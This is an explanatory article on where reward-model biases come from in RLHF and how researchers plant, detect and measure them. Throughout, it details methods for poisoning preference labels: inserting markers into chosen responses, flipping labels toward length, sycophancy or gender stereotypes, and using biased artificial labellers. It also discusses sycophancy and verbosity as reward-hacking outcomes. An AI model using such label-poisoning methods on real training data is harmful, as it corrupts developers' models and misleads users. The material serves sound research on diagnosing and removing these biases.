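# Planting and Removing Biases in Preference Labels: Controlled Experiments on Reward Models

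## Why can't we tell where a reward model's bias came from by looking at it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train language models to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is itself trained on comparisons in which people, or other AI systems, pick the better of two responses. Its scores reflect quality well enough to be useful, but they also tend to rise with features that have little to do with quality, such as length, bold text or agreement with the user. Measuring such a tendency is fairly easy, but finding its cause is much harder, so some researchers deliberately put biases into the training data and study what happens to them.

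### From preference pairs to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label recording which was chosen and which rejected. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, set out the usual recipe. Developers start from a language model that already follows instructions and add a small output layer, with random initial weights, that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. They then train the whole network on the pairs using the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

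P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the chosen response already scores one point higher, the pair adds 0.31 to the total loss. If it scores one point lower, the pair adds 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward the order in the label. The labeller's reason doesn't affect this calculation, because the record is the same whether they picked a response for its length or because it includes a step the other response is missing.

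*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes the reward model as the optimisation target for the training that follows. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N responses and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model's weights to raise the average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, so that its probabilities, relative to the starting model's, act as an implicit score.

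All of these can pass a bias on to the finished chatbot. When Bu and colleagues ran PPO against an ordinary reward model, the average response grew from 198 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 261.

### When is a preference a bias?

A bias here is a preference for a feature that should not matter. *DynaCF* (2026) uses the related term "shortcut learning" for reliance on patterns that predict the training labels but do not fit the intended task. It lists length, formatting, markers of confidence and template-like phrases as common examples.

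Length is the standard example, and people disagree about whether favoring longer answers is a bias at all. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers. It preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones. But repeating the same answer three times, which adds words but no information, brought the win rate below 50%. Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. Text repeated three times is unusual, though, so this result does not rule out a preference for ordinary padding. Bu and colleagues argue that how much length matters depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a fuller answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy.

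Holding correctness fixed is one way around the dispute. For *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) wrote a correct answer, a padded version of it and an incorrect answer to school maths problems, averaging 171, 477 and 184 words respectively. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. None of the five reward models they tested did. An older one favoured the padding, while several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to score a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues link the reversal to the newer models' training data, which the developers had curated to discourage verbosity. This is plausible, but the old and new models also differ in their pretrained networks and in much else about their training, so the comparison cannot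 show which difference caused the reversal.

### Several routes to the same scores

The simplest explanation for a bias is that the labellers like the feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Findeis and colleagues that an AI annotator told to favour the longer response reproduces 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on rival chatbots' answers. The paper also notes that part of the link between length and reward reflects real content, which labellers are right to value.

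The feature may also happen to accompany quality, or whatever else decides the label, in the sampled responses. *RM-R1* (2025) documents an extreme case in Skywork, a widely used collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. In roughly 30% of the data, mostly maths and code, the rejected responses all contained a stray formatting token that marks the start of a chat turn, and the chosen responses did not. A reward model could get all of these pairs right by detecting the token alone.

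A reward model can also inherit a bias from its pretrained network. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings. They then scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based model did, and words about love and relationships lower. On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. The study shows that reward models inherit value biases from pretraining, but it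 doesn't show that inheritance explains any bias toward length or formatting.

That leaves the learning procedure, which may overuse features that are easy to learn. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that verbosity persists partly because length is easier to represent in a single score than conciseness, so it receives too much weight. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general theory that treats learning as data compression. In this theory, a network relies on a simple shortcut until it has enough data that a complex feature's better predictions save more bits than it takes to describe the feature. If so, labellers with the same habits could produce a heavily biased reward model from a small dataset and a less biased one from a larger dataset. However, the theory is about supervised learning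 in general, and how far it applies to reward models is an empirical question.

To see why the finished scores cannot separate these explanations, take a reward model that gives a longer answer 0.62 points more than a shorter one of the same quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula that is a predicted preference of 65%. Any of the following could lie behind it:

- Labellers had a mild taste for length and picked the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. Training copied them.
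- Labellers cared only about correctness. In the sampled pairs the longer answer was the correct one 65% of the time, and the network, which could register length far more reliably than it could check the working, learned length.
- The labels favoured neither long nor short answers. The pretrained network started out with higher scores for long text, and there were too few pairs to train that away.
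- The labels favoured the longer answer only 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.20 points. Training inflated the gap to 0.62.

Anyone who has only the reward model will measure 0.62 in every case. Having the labels too helps a little, since a rate of 50% or 55% would count against simple copying. But a preference for length produces the same 65% in the labels as a preference for correctness when correctness correlates with length, and real datasets may well mix all of these causes. Lamparth and colleagues formalize the general problem: many reward functions fit the same preference data, collecting more data does not by itself remove the ambiguity, and a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

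### Comparing reward models with human votes

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 queries to add the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both responses in each pair had been rewritten. Three people voted on each pair, and four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, scored the same pairs.

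The difference in each feature between the two responses was then correlated with which response was chosen, on a scale from −1 to +1. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for the human votes and +0.36 for the choices of a strong reward model. People slightly tended to pick responses with less of these features, while the reward model tended to pick responses with more. For length, the reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and the voters preferred it in 33.7%.

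This looks like amplification, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may be turning subtle patterns in the data into much stronger preferences. They found some further support in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, where the labels' correlations with length, vagueness or sycophancy were close to those in the new votes. The training labels therefore do not obviously contain the preference the reward models show.

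The voters were crowdworkers (for vagueness, the researchers themselves), and they judged rewritten answers that appeared nowhere in the training data. The reward models learned from a different set of labels, most of which did not come from people. According to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), humans labelled about 17% of the pairs in the collection's original release, GPT-4 about 10%, and another reward model, ArmoRM, the remaining 73%. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from a small Llama model above answers from much larger ones, and they adjusted its scores by hand before selecting pairs. If ArmoRM also leans toward jargon, a reward model trained on its choices could copy that leaning and still disagree with most human voters.

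Whether a reward model appears to have amplified a bias depends on what it is compared with. When only one response in a training pair used jargon, that response was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models preferred the jargon version 47.5% of the time and the new voters 20.9%. The reward models therefore appear to have amplified a preference for jargon when compared with the voters, but if anything to have weakened it when compared with the training labels. The opposite is true of lists, which the training labels favoured 65.5% of the time and the reward models 89.5%, while the voters liked them about as much as the reward models did.

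The training figures are also hard to interpret, because features often occur together. Suppose labellers add one point for extra length and subtract one for vagueness, and the longer response is also the vaguer one in nine pairs out of ten. In those nine, the two preferences cancel and the labels split evenly. In the tenth, the responses are equally specific and the longer one wins 73% of the time. Overall, the longer response wins only 52% of the time, and the correlation between length and winning is close to zero. A reward model that has learned both preferences exactly will still give the longer of two equally specific responses a 73% chance of winning. A researcher comparing that figure with the 52% in the labels would wrongly conclude that training had magnified the bias.

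Rewriting only partly removes this problem from the test pairs. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample pair for length, the longer answer about exercise also mentions "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels, so it adds jargon and information as well as words. The correlation also reflects only which response the reward model scored higher, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent gap in scores counts as much as a large one.

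### Changing the labels and nothing else

An intervention would settle the question. A researcher prepares two versions of the labels for one set of prompts and responses, differing only in how often they favour the feature under test. The pretrained network, the number and order of the pairs, and the training settings stay the same. The researcher trains a reward model on each version and compares the two models' scores on matched pairs of responses, made to differ only in that feature. Christian and colleagues applied the same logic to the pretrained network, swapping it while holding the labels fixed.

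Such a design addresses the competing explanations one at a time. Both reward models start from the same network, so any bias from pretraining appears in both and largely cancels out when they are compared. If the researcher plants the preference artificially, for instance by adding a rare word to responses at random, the word is unrelated to quality and cannot be a proxy for it. The researcher also knows how strong a preference went into the labels and can compare the learned preference with it, a comparison the new human votes could not provide. Two training runs on identical labels can still differ slightly by chance, so a careful experiment repeats each run with several random seeds.

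The same method works on an existing bias. The researcher neutralises it by changing, removing or adding pairs until the labels no longer favour the feature, such as length. Bharadwaj and colleagues took a step in this direction by fine-tuning their reward models on extra pairs in which the biased response loses. If a reward model trained from scratch on the neutralised labels still scores longer answers higher, the labels' overall preference for length cannot have been the only source of the bias.

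## How do experimenters plant a known bias in preference labels?

An experimenter can plant a bias by adding pairs, editing responses, flipping labels or replacing the labeller. They can also leave the labels alone and arrange for the better responses to share an irrelevant feature. The method determines what else changes along with the bias and what a figure such as "10% biased data" means.

### Adding pairs and editing responses

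The simplest design adds new pairs to the original data without changing the existing ones. To plant a bias toward bold text, the experimenter takes an answer with bold phrases, makes a copy without the bold, labels the bold version as the winner, and repeats this for a few hundred prompts. The two responses differ only in formatting, so nothing else can explain the label. But near-identical pairs are rare in ordinary preference data, so this preference may be easier for a network to learn than a natural one. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind with bold text and lists, and reports each amount of added data as a share of the data.

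Another approach is to insert a marker into responses already in the dataset. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models less sensitive to irrelevant features, used about 700,000 preference pairs and added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of chosen responses with probability 0.1, leaving the labels unchanged. A different probability would change how many pairs carry the added phrase, here roughly 70,000, but the labels would still favour it every time because it was added only to chosen responses.

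To plant a weaker preference, an experimenter can mark some rejected responses too. Say the marker goes into 30% of chosen responses and, independently, 10% of rejected ones. Out of 10,000 pairs, about 2,700 will have it only in the chosen response and 700 only in the rejected one. The conditional rate, meaning the share of labels that favour the marked response when exactly one response has the marker, is then 2,700 out of 3,400, or 79%. Under the Bradley-Terry model this amounts to a fixed bonus for the marked response:

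bonus = log[(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.7)] = 1.35 points

The bonus is the same whether the two responses are close in quality or far apart, because the insertion depends only on the label.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) used the number of small blue diamond emojis as a graded marker. They took pairs of one safe and one unsafe response where the existing annotations favoured the safe one, and drew two different numbers between 0 and 8 for each pair. With probability 0.95 the safe response received the larger number of diamonds, and otherwise a coin flip decided which response did. The response with more diamonds was therefore preferred 97.5% of the time. The labels depend entirely on safety, so a network that recognised safety perfectly would gain nothing from counting diamonds.

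### Changing the labels or the labeller

Label flipping plants a bias by changing which answer is marked as preferred, without changing the text. Suppose the experimenter wants to plant a bias towards longer answers, and a labeller preferred a 40-word answer to a 120-word one. The experimenter flips that label with a set probability, say 20%. If the labeller already preferred the longer answer, the label stays the same. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used the same method to plant gender stereotypes in job recommendations.

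Some of the shorter answers won because they were better, so flipping their labels gives the network false information about quality as well as a preference for length. Flipping also gives a larger bonus to long responses that are worse, rather than the same bonus to all of them. If labellers would pick the longer of two responses half the time, flipping 20% of the contrary labels raises the rate to 60%, a change of 0.41 points under the Bradley-Terry model. If they would pick it only 10% of the time, because it is clearly worse, the rate rises to 28%, a change of 1.25 points.

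An experimenter can also discard the original labels and have an artificial judge label every pair by a known rule. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their simulated expert, Alice, multiplies the four ratings by 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33 and picks the response with the higher total. One version of their simulated non-expert, Bob, uses 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, and so rewards the verbosity that Alice penalises. If a concise response is rated 4, 4, 2 and 2 and a wordy one 3, 4, 3 and 4, Alice prefers the concise response by 6.28 to 5.05, while Bob prefers the wordy one by 28.6 to 20.6. Across five versions of Bob, the two labellers agreed on about 73% of pairs.

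Experimenters can also choose how strongly an artificial labeller is biased. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods using one with its bias set to 0 and then to 0.5.

If a language model judges the responses, the experimenter only partly knows the rule it follows. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated 13 annotators by prompting several language models in different ways. The pool agreed with the majority of three human votes 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). It also preferred longer responses, as the human annotators did, so an experimenter who used it to plant some other bias would get a length preference in the labels as well.

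Dubois and colleagues also flipped 25% of the simulated labels used for training at random, to imitate human inconsistency. Random flips pull every rate toward 50%, so they do not plant a preference. A 64% preference for longer responses, for example, would shrink to 57%.

### Making the feature accompany quality

A bias can also enter the data when every label is correct. In another experiment, Moya and colleagues generated pairs of fictional hotel profiles and calculated each hotel's value from its price, its distance from a convention center, its star rating and random noise. They always labeled the more valuable hotel as preferred. Seven other fields, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, had no effect on value. But for each hotel, with probability 0.85, the researchers set all seven to reflect its value, so better hotels also tended to look grander.

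In one of their examples, the preferred hotel costs $101 a night, is 5.7 miles from the convention center and has 4.5 stars, while the rejected hotel costs $452, is 9 miles away and has 2.5 stars. The preferred hotel also has a larger lobby, at 3,358 square feet against 550. The label is correct, but a network could predict it from lobby size alone. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a similar experiment with keywords that appeared in the better responses.

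This design resembles the way a natural bias might arise, and it shares the ambiguity of natural data. *RRM* proves that the labels cannot separate a feature from quality when the two correlate perfectly. Moya and colleagues kept the correlation imperfect. About 15% of their hotels had random values in the seven fields, which gave the network some evidence that those fields did not matter.

### What does a dose of 20% mean?

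A dose can mean the probability of flipping a label or the share of all pairs whose labels change, and these figures can differ widely for the same dataset. Suppose labellers chose the longer response in 5,500 of 10,000 pairs, and an experimenter flips 20% of the other 4,500 labels. That changes 900 labels, or 9% of the total, and raises the longer response's win rate from 55% to 64%. One researcher could describe this as a 20% dose and another as a 9% dose. Imposing "longer wins" on a random 20% of all pairs would give the same result on average, because the rule changes nothing where the longer response had already won.

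The experimenter could instead leave the 10,000 pairs unchanged and add 900 in which the response with a new marker is always preferred. The biased pairs are then 900 of 10,900, or 8.3% of the data. This share is slightly below 9%, but the conditional rate is 100% because the marker appears only in the added pairs. After the flipping, 3,600 labels still favour the shorter response. Comparing the two doses only as shares of the data would hide this difference.

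*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows how to convert a change in the conditional rate into reward points for a single pair of responses. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose chance of preferring one response has shifted by δ, the overall chance moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. If the reward model fits the labels exactly, a shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 points to the gap between the two responses' scores. By the same formula, a shift from 55% to 64% adds 0.37 points.

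### Can anyone find the flipped labels afterwards?

In their main experiment, Min and colleagues flipped labels to test a method for detecting biased labels. They drew 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. To plant a length bias, they marked the longer response as preferred in 20% of the pairs, which changed 984 of the 15,000 labels (6.56%).

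For sycophancy, the researchers drew another 15,000 pairs from a part of the dataset where they expected more sycophantic responses. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. They flipped the label wherever the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels, or about 626. They left the label unchanged where the gap was larger, so the data still contained some clear preferences against flattery. The ratings are imprecise. In a check on 100 responses, they correlated at 0.56 with the researchers' own ratings, compared with 0.62 between the two researchers.

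Min and colleagues flipped fewer labels for sycophancy than for length, but they may have planted a stronger preference for it. In their validation data, the longer response won 57% of the time, so flipping 6.56% of labels in its favor would raise that rate to about 64%. The sycophancy ratings differed in only 321 of 1,071 validation pairs, and the more sycophantic response won 47% of those. If the training data were similar, flipping 4.17% of all labels would have raised that rate to about 61%, twice as large a shift as for length. These estimates are rough, because the 984 flips among 3,000 pairs suggest that the longer response won closer to 67% of the time in the training data before any labels were flipped.

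Min and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on each dataset, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. To look for the flipped labels they used influence functions, which estimate how a model's errors on chosen test examples would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence of pair i = −(∇L_val)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

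Here ∇ℓᵢ describes how the loss on pair i changes with the network's weights, and ∇L_val does the same for a validation set. H is the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would move. H is too big to compute for a large network, so the researchers approximated it. A positive influence means that giving the pair more weight would increase the validation loss. For the length bias, the validation set was 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. A label flipped toward the longer response should make errors on those pairs more likely, and so have a high influence score.

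| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| AUC, influence scores | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC, best of four simpler scores | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Average precision, influence scores | 0.237 | 0.121 |
| Unflipped labels wrongly flagged, at a threshold that catches 80% of the flipped ones | 33.6% | 51.1% |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly picked flipped pair scores higher than a randomly picked unflipped one, so guessing would give 0.5. Influence scores have a much higher AUC than the alternatives, but they would still produce many false alarms because flipped labels are rare. Catching 80% of the length flips would mean finding about 790 of them and wrongly flagging about 4,700 other pairs, so only one flagged pair in seven would be a planted flip. For sycophancy, it would be about one in sixteen.

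Some of the false alarms may be real labelling errors. When Min and colleagues applied the length method to the original dataset, with no labels flipped, human annotators disagreed with 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Two of the four annotators were co-authors, but no annotator could see the original labels.

The method also depends on knowing which bias to look for. With a validation set in which the longer response had won, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing. With a validation set of short winning responses from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was 0.620.

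Planting the length bias had the expected effect on the reward models. On validation pairs where the shorter response had won, accuracy was 58.5% after training on the original labels and 49.9% after training on the planted ones. Where the longer response had won, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 44.9%. But these figures imply that the reward model trained on the original labels matched only 49% of the validation labels overall, no better than guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much of a planted bias a competent reward model would learn. With the planted sycophancy bias, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 55.6% on the pairs where the less sycophantic response had won, a difference of 12 pairs out of 171.

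Min and colleagues also tried to remove the planted bias by flipping the labels with the highest influence scores and retraining. When they flipped 9.84% of the length labels, 1.5 times as many as they had planted, accuracy on the pairs with short winners reached 64.1%, higher than with the original labels. They suggest that this removed some bias already in the dataset. However, accuracy on the pairs with long winners dropped to 38.1%, so the extra flips may have planted a preference for short responses.

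### Ruling out other explanations

A reward model that favours the planted feature may not have learned this from the planted labels, so the most basic control is to train a reward model on the original data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, the reward model trained without planted pairs already preferred bold text in 57.5% of matched pairs. Only the increase above that figure can count as an effect of planting. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise reports changes in performance relative to a reward model trained on the unperturbed dataset.

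A marker may also affect the scores just by being in the text. To check, the experimenter can insert it equally often into chosen and rejected responses and leave the labels unchanged. If the reward model still gives higher scores to responses with the marker, a planted correlation between the marker and being chosen cannot be the cause. When the bias is planted by flipping labels, the experimenter can instead flip the same number at random to measure how much of the effect comes from wrong labels in general.

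The experimenter also has to balance length and quality between the two responses. "Sure, here is the response:" adds five words, so a reward model that gives longer responses higher scores would favour it even without the planted bias. Adding a neutral phrase of the same length to the other response removes that advantage. Quality is harder to balance because the experimenter has to measure it first. In the diamond experiment, Moya and colleagues used only pairs in which the same language model had written both responses, so the network could not use a better model's style to predict which response was preferred.

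Moya and colleagues ran their main language model experiments with three seeds, drawing new data each time, to allow for chance differences between runs. They also ran a larger model, Qwen3-4B, with a single seed. In one series of runs with this model, they added corrective pairs to the hotel data to reduce its reliance on the seven irrelevant fields. Adding more pairs generally helped, but accuracy on a test where the fields were misleading fell from 55.7% to 46.0% when they went from 300 pairs to 400. With only one seed, there is no way to tell whether that drop was due to chance.

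Finally, the test prompts should be new, since a network can memorise its training pairs. It also helps to vary how the feature relates to quality. Moya and colleagues did this with three versions of 2,000 new pairs and found that their hotel model, before any correction, had learned to rely on irrelevant fields. It was right 97.8% of the time when those fields tracked value as they had in training, 73.4% when they were unrelated to value, and 30.5% when they made better hotels look worse.

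A reward model can become more accurate on new pairs without becoming any less sensitive to the planted feature, which is why matched pairs are important. In one version of the diamond experiment, Moya and colleagues continued training an existing model with 2,000 corrective pairs. Its accuracy at picking the safe response when diamonds were unrelated to safety rose from 71.1% to 81.7%. But the average squared gap between its scores for the same response with and without diamonds also grew, from 20.7 to 24.7.

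## What counts as copying, amplifying or weakening a bias?

A squared gap of 20.7 in the diamond experiment means that diamonds typically moved a response's score by about 4.5 points. This counts as amplification only if the labels justified a smaller shift. To judge any such result, a researcher needs a prediction of what a reward model should learn from a given set of labels.

### The bonus that the labels justify

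Take two responses that are identical except that one contains a marker, and suppose labellers pick the marked one with probability p. Call the difference between their scores b, the marker's bonus, and write σ(b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b)) for the probability that the reward model gives to the marked response. The average loss on such pairs is

average loss = −p log σ(b) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(b))

The slope of this curve is σ(b) − p. Frankel and colleagues derive the same term, predicted probability minus label, for the push that any single pair exerts on the network's weights. While the predicted probability is below p, training raises the bonus, and once it is above p, training lowers it. The two balance where σ(b) = p, which gives

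b = log(p / (1 − p))

A reward model copies a bias faithfully when the bonus it gives the marker equals the log-odds of the labellers' preference. That bonus is 0.41 points for a 60% preference, 1.39 points for an 80% preference, and 4.60 points for a 99% preference. A model that gives a larger bonus has amplified the preference, and one that gives a smaller bonus has weakened it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and responses of varying quality that either agree with it or correct it. They assume unlimited data, a network that can represent any set of scores, and labellers whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The expected loss then has two parts. One comes from the labellers' inconsistency, which no reward model can reduce, and the other reaches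 zero only when the model's probabilities match the labellers'. When the loss is minimised, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing response. Under these assumptions, reward modelling copies every bias exactly, so it can amplify or weaken a bias only if at least one assumption fails.

A faithful copy can look like amplification when features occur together, as the earlier example of length and vagueness showed. Differences in quality can also make it look that way, even if they are unrelated to the marker. Suppose the marker is worth 1.39 points to labellers, enough to win 80% of otherwise equal pairs. In the training data, the marked response is two points better than its rival half the time and two points worse the other half. It wins 97% of the first group and 35% of the second, for a conditional rate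 of 66%. A reward model that has learned the labellers' preferences perfectly will still give the marked response an 80% chance on matched pairs, which looks like amplification when compared with 66%. A logistic regression that includes quality as well as the marker avoids this error by recovering the right bonus. Comparing the model's probabilities with the labels on the same held-out pairs also avoids it.

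Inserting the marker according to existing labels avoids the problem. In the earlier example, the marker went into 30% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones, so better responses received it more often. This exactly offsets the dilution, so the conditional rate of 79% does correspond to the bonus of 1.35 points.

### Why a faithful copy can win every matched pair

A reward model that has learned exactly a 60% preference scores the marked response 0.41 points higher in every matched pair, so its matched-pair win rate is 100%. The win rate would also be 100% if the model had learned a preference of 51% or 99%. Labellers with a 60% preference sometimes pick the other response, but a reward model always gives the same response the same score.

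Real win rates fall short of 100% because the bonus varies between pairs. Rewriting a response to add a feature also changes other things about it, and a network may score the same marker differently in different contexts. If the bonus averages 0.41 points and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the win rate is 98%. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it is 79%, and with 1.6 it is 60%. Only the last figure matches the win rate in the labels, and only by coincidence.

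*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports a preference for lists in 65.5% of the training labels and 89.5% of the reward models' choices, but this increase is not evidence that the models amplified the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated the second figure by counting the pairs in which the list scored higher. A 65.5% preference justifies a score advantage of 0.64 points, and a model that gave lists exactly that advantage could prefer them in up to 100% of the pairs.

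Their "miscalibration rate" has a similar weakness. It is the share of pairs in which the response that the reward model scores higher differs from the one that most of three voters preferred. Suppose each voter independently prefers the marked response 60% of the time, so the majority prefers it in 65% of pairs. A reward model that had copied the 60% exactly would score the marked response higher in every pair, and so would differ from the majority in 35% of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues reported an average of 39.4%, but we can learn little from that figure alone about whether the models' preferences were too strong.

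The finding on length looks stronger when the reward models are compared with a faithful copy of the voters' preference. The voters tended to prefer the shorter response, so a faithful copy would penalise length and should score the longer response higher in well under half of matched pairs, perhaps in none. The reward models, which had learned from different labels, scored the longer response higher in most pairs, so their bias differed from the voters' in direction as well as strength.

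### Measuring the strength of a preference

Two other measures account for the size of each gap. The average gap is the mean difference in score. To get the implied choice probability, researchers apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each gap and average the results. They can then compare this percentage with the rate in the labels.

The average score gap and the average choice probability can disagree with the win rate and with each other. Shapira and colleagues prove that labellers can prefer agreeing responses in most comparisons while a perfectly fitted reward model gives those responses a lower average score. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are slightly appealing and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. The labels then favour agreement 54% of the time overall. A perfect reward model scores the agreeing response higher in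 90% of pairs, but its average gap is −0.09 points, because the gap is 0.41 in those pairs and −4.60 in the rest. Its average choice probability is 54%, the same as in the labels. The average choice probability is the better measure of whether a model copied a rate, and the average gap is more sensitive to a few extreme responses.

Both measures depend on the scale of the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains where the unit comes from. The standard model assumes that each response has a fixed value and that an annotator's judgment adds a random error from a standard logistic distribution. One point is thus a fixed amount relative to the annotators' inconsistency. A trained network may not keep this unit on new text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, adds that the zero level of the scores is arbitrary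 for each prompt, and recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step before reading scores as probabilities.

Gaps need scaling because reward models can differ in the overall size of their scores. For example, one model might give a marker 0.41 points and a clearly better answer 2 points, while a second model, trained for longer, gives them 0.81 and 4. The second model's scores are all about twice as large, but the two models rank every set of responses identically, and the second doesn't favor the marker more, relative to answer quality. Comparing the raw gaps would wrongly suggest that the bias had doubled.

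One solution is to divide all of a model's gaps by the number that makes its probabilities best fit held-out labels. The rescaled gaps are then in the same unit as the labels and can be compared with log(p / (1 − p)). Another is to divide by the spread of the model's scores. To compare gaps across prompts, Shapira and colleagues divide the gap for each prompt by the standard deviation of the scores of 128 responses sampled for that prompt. This shows how much a feature counts relative to everything else that moves the score, which is useful for comparing models but doesn't show whether a model has copied a bias. A model that can barely tell good answers from bad ones has a narrow spread, so an ordinary bonus looks large after the division.

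Public reward models vary in how well they keep to the right scale. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model must pick the best of four responses. They grouped the predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with how often its predictions were right. Accurate models tended to be well calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. A model's probabilities therefore need checking even when its accuracy is high. The check also needs the right comparison, because a reward model that has accurately copied inconsistent labellers would look underconfident on questions with one clearly correct answer.

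Good calibration on average can also hide a bias. Thies and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain for two groups of days, when it actually rains on 20% of the days in one group and 40% in the other. Similarly, when a reward model gives its preferred response a 70% chance of winning, that response might actually win 60% of the time if it has the marker and 80% if it doesn't. The model then overrates the marker even though its average is correct. A researcher looking for amplification should therefore check calibration separately for preferred responses that have the marker.

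### Flipped labels plant an uneven preference

Because flipping labels gives worse responses a larger bonus, no single number describes the planted bias. Suppose labellers chose the marked response with probability p₀, and the experimenter flips each contrary label with probability q. The new probability is

p₁ = p₀ + q(1 − p₀)

and the shift in the justified score gap is

shift = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

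For q = 20%, the results are:

| Chance of being chosen before flipping | After flipping | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.8% | 3.26 |
| 10% | 28% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.23 |

Flipping makes a marked response win at least 20% of the time, however bad it is, so the shift in its favor grows without limit as the response gets worse. As the response gets better, the shift levels off at 0.22 points. Flipping labels toward a gender stereotype, as *From Constitutions to Control* did, therefore shifts preferences most in pairs where the stereotyped answer was plainly worse.

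The formula in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which is about raters whose judgment shifts under stress, also covers label flipping:

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Here f is the share of labels from affected raters and δ is the change in their preference. In the paper's example, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, which moves an evenly matched pair from 50% to 53% and adds 0.12 points. Moving a pair from 90% to 93%, also a change of three percentage points, adds 0.39 points. Label flipping is the special case in which a fraction q of raters always picks the marked response, so f = q and δ = 1 − p₀.

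The formula gives the same average shift whether raters are stressed independently or all at once, but shared conditions make the shift harder to estimate. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. A researcher may then be comparing the reward model with an uncertain label rate.

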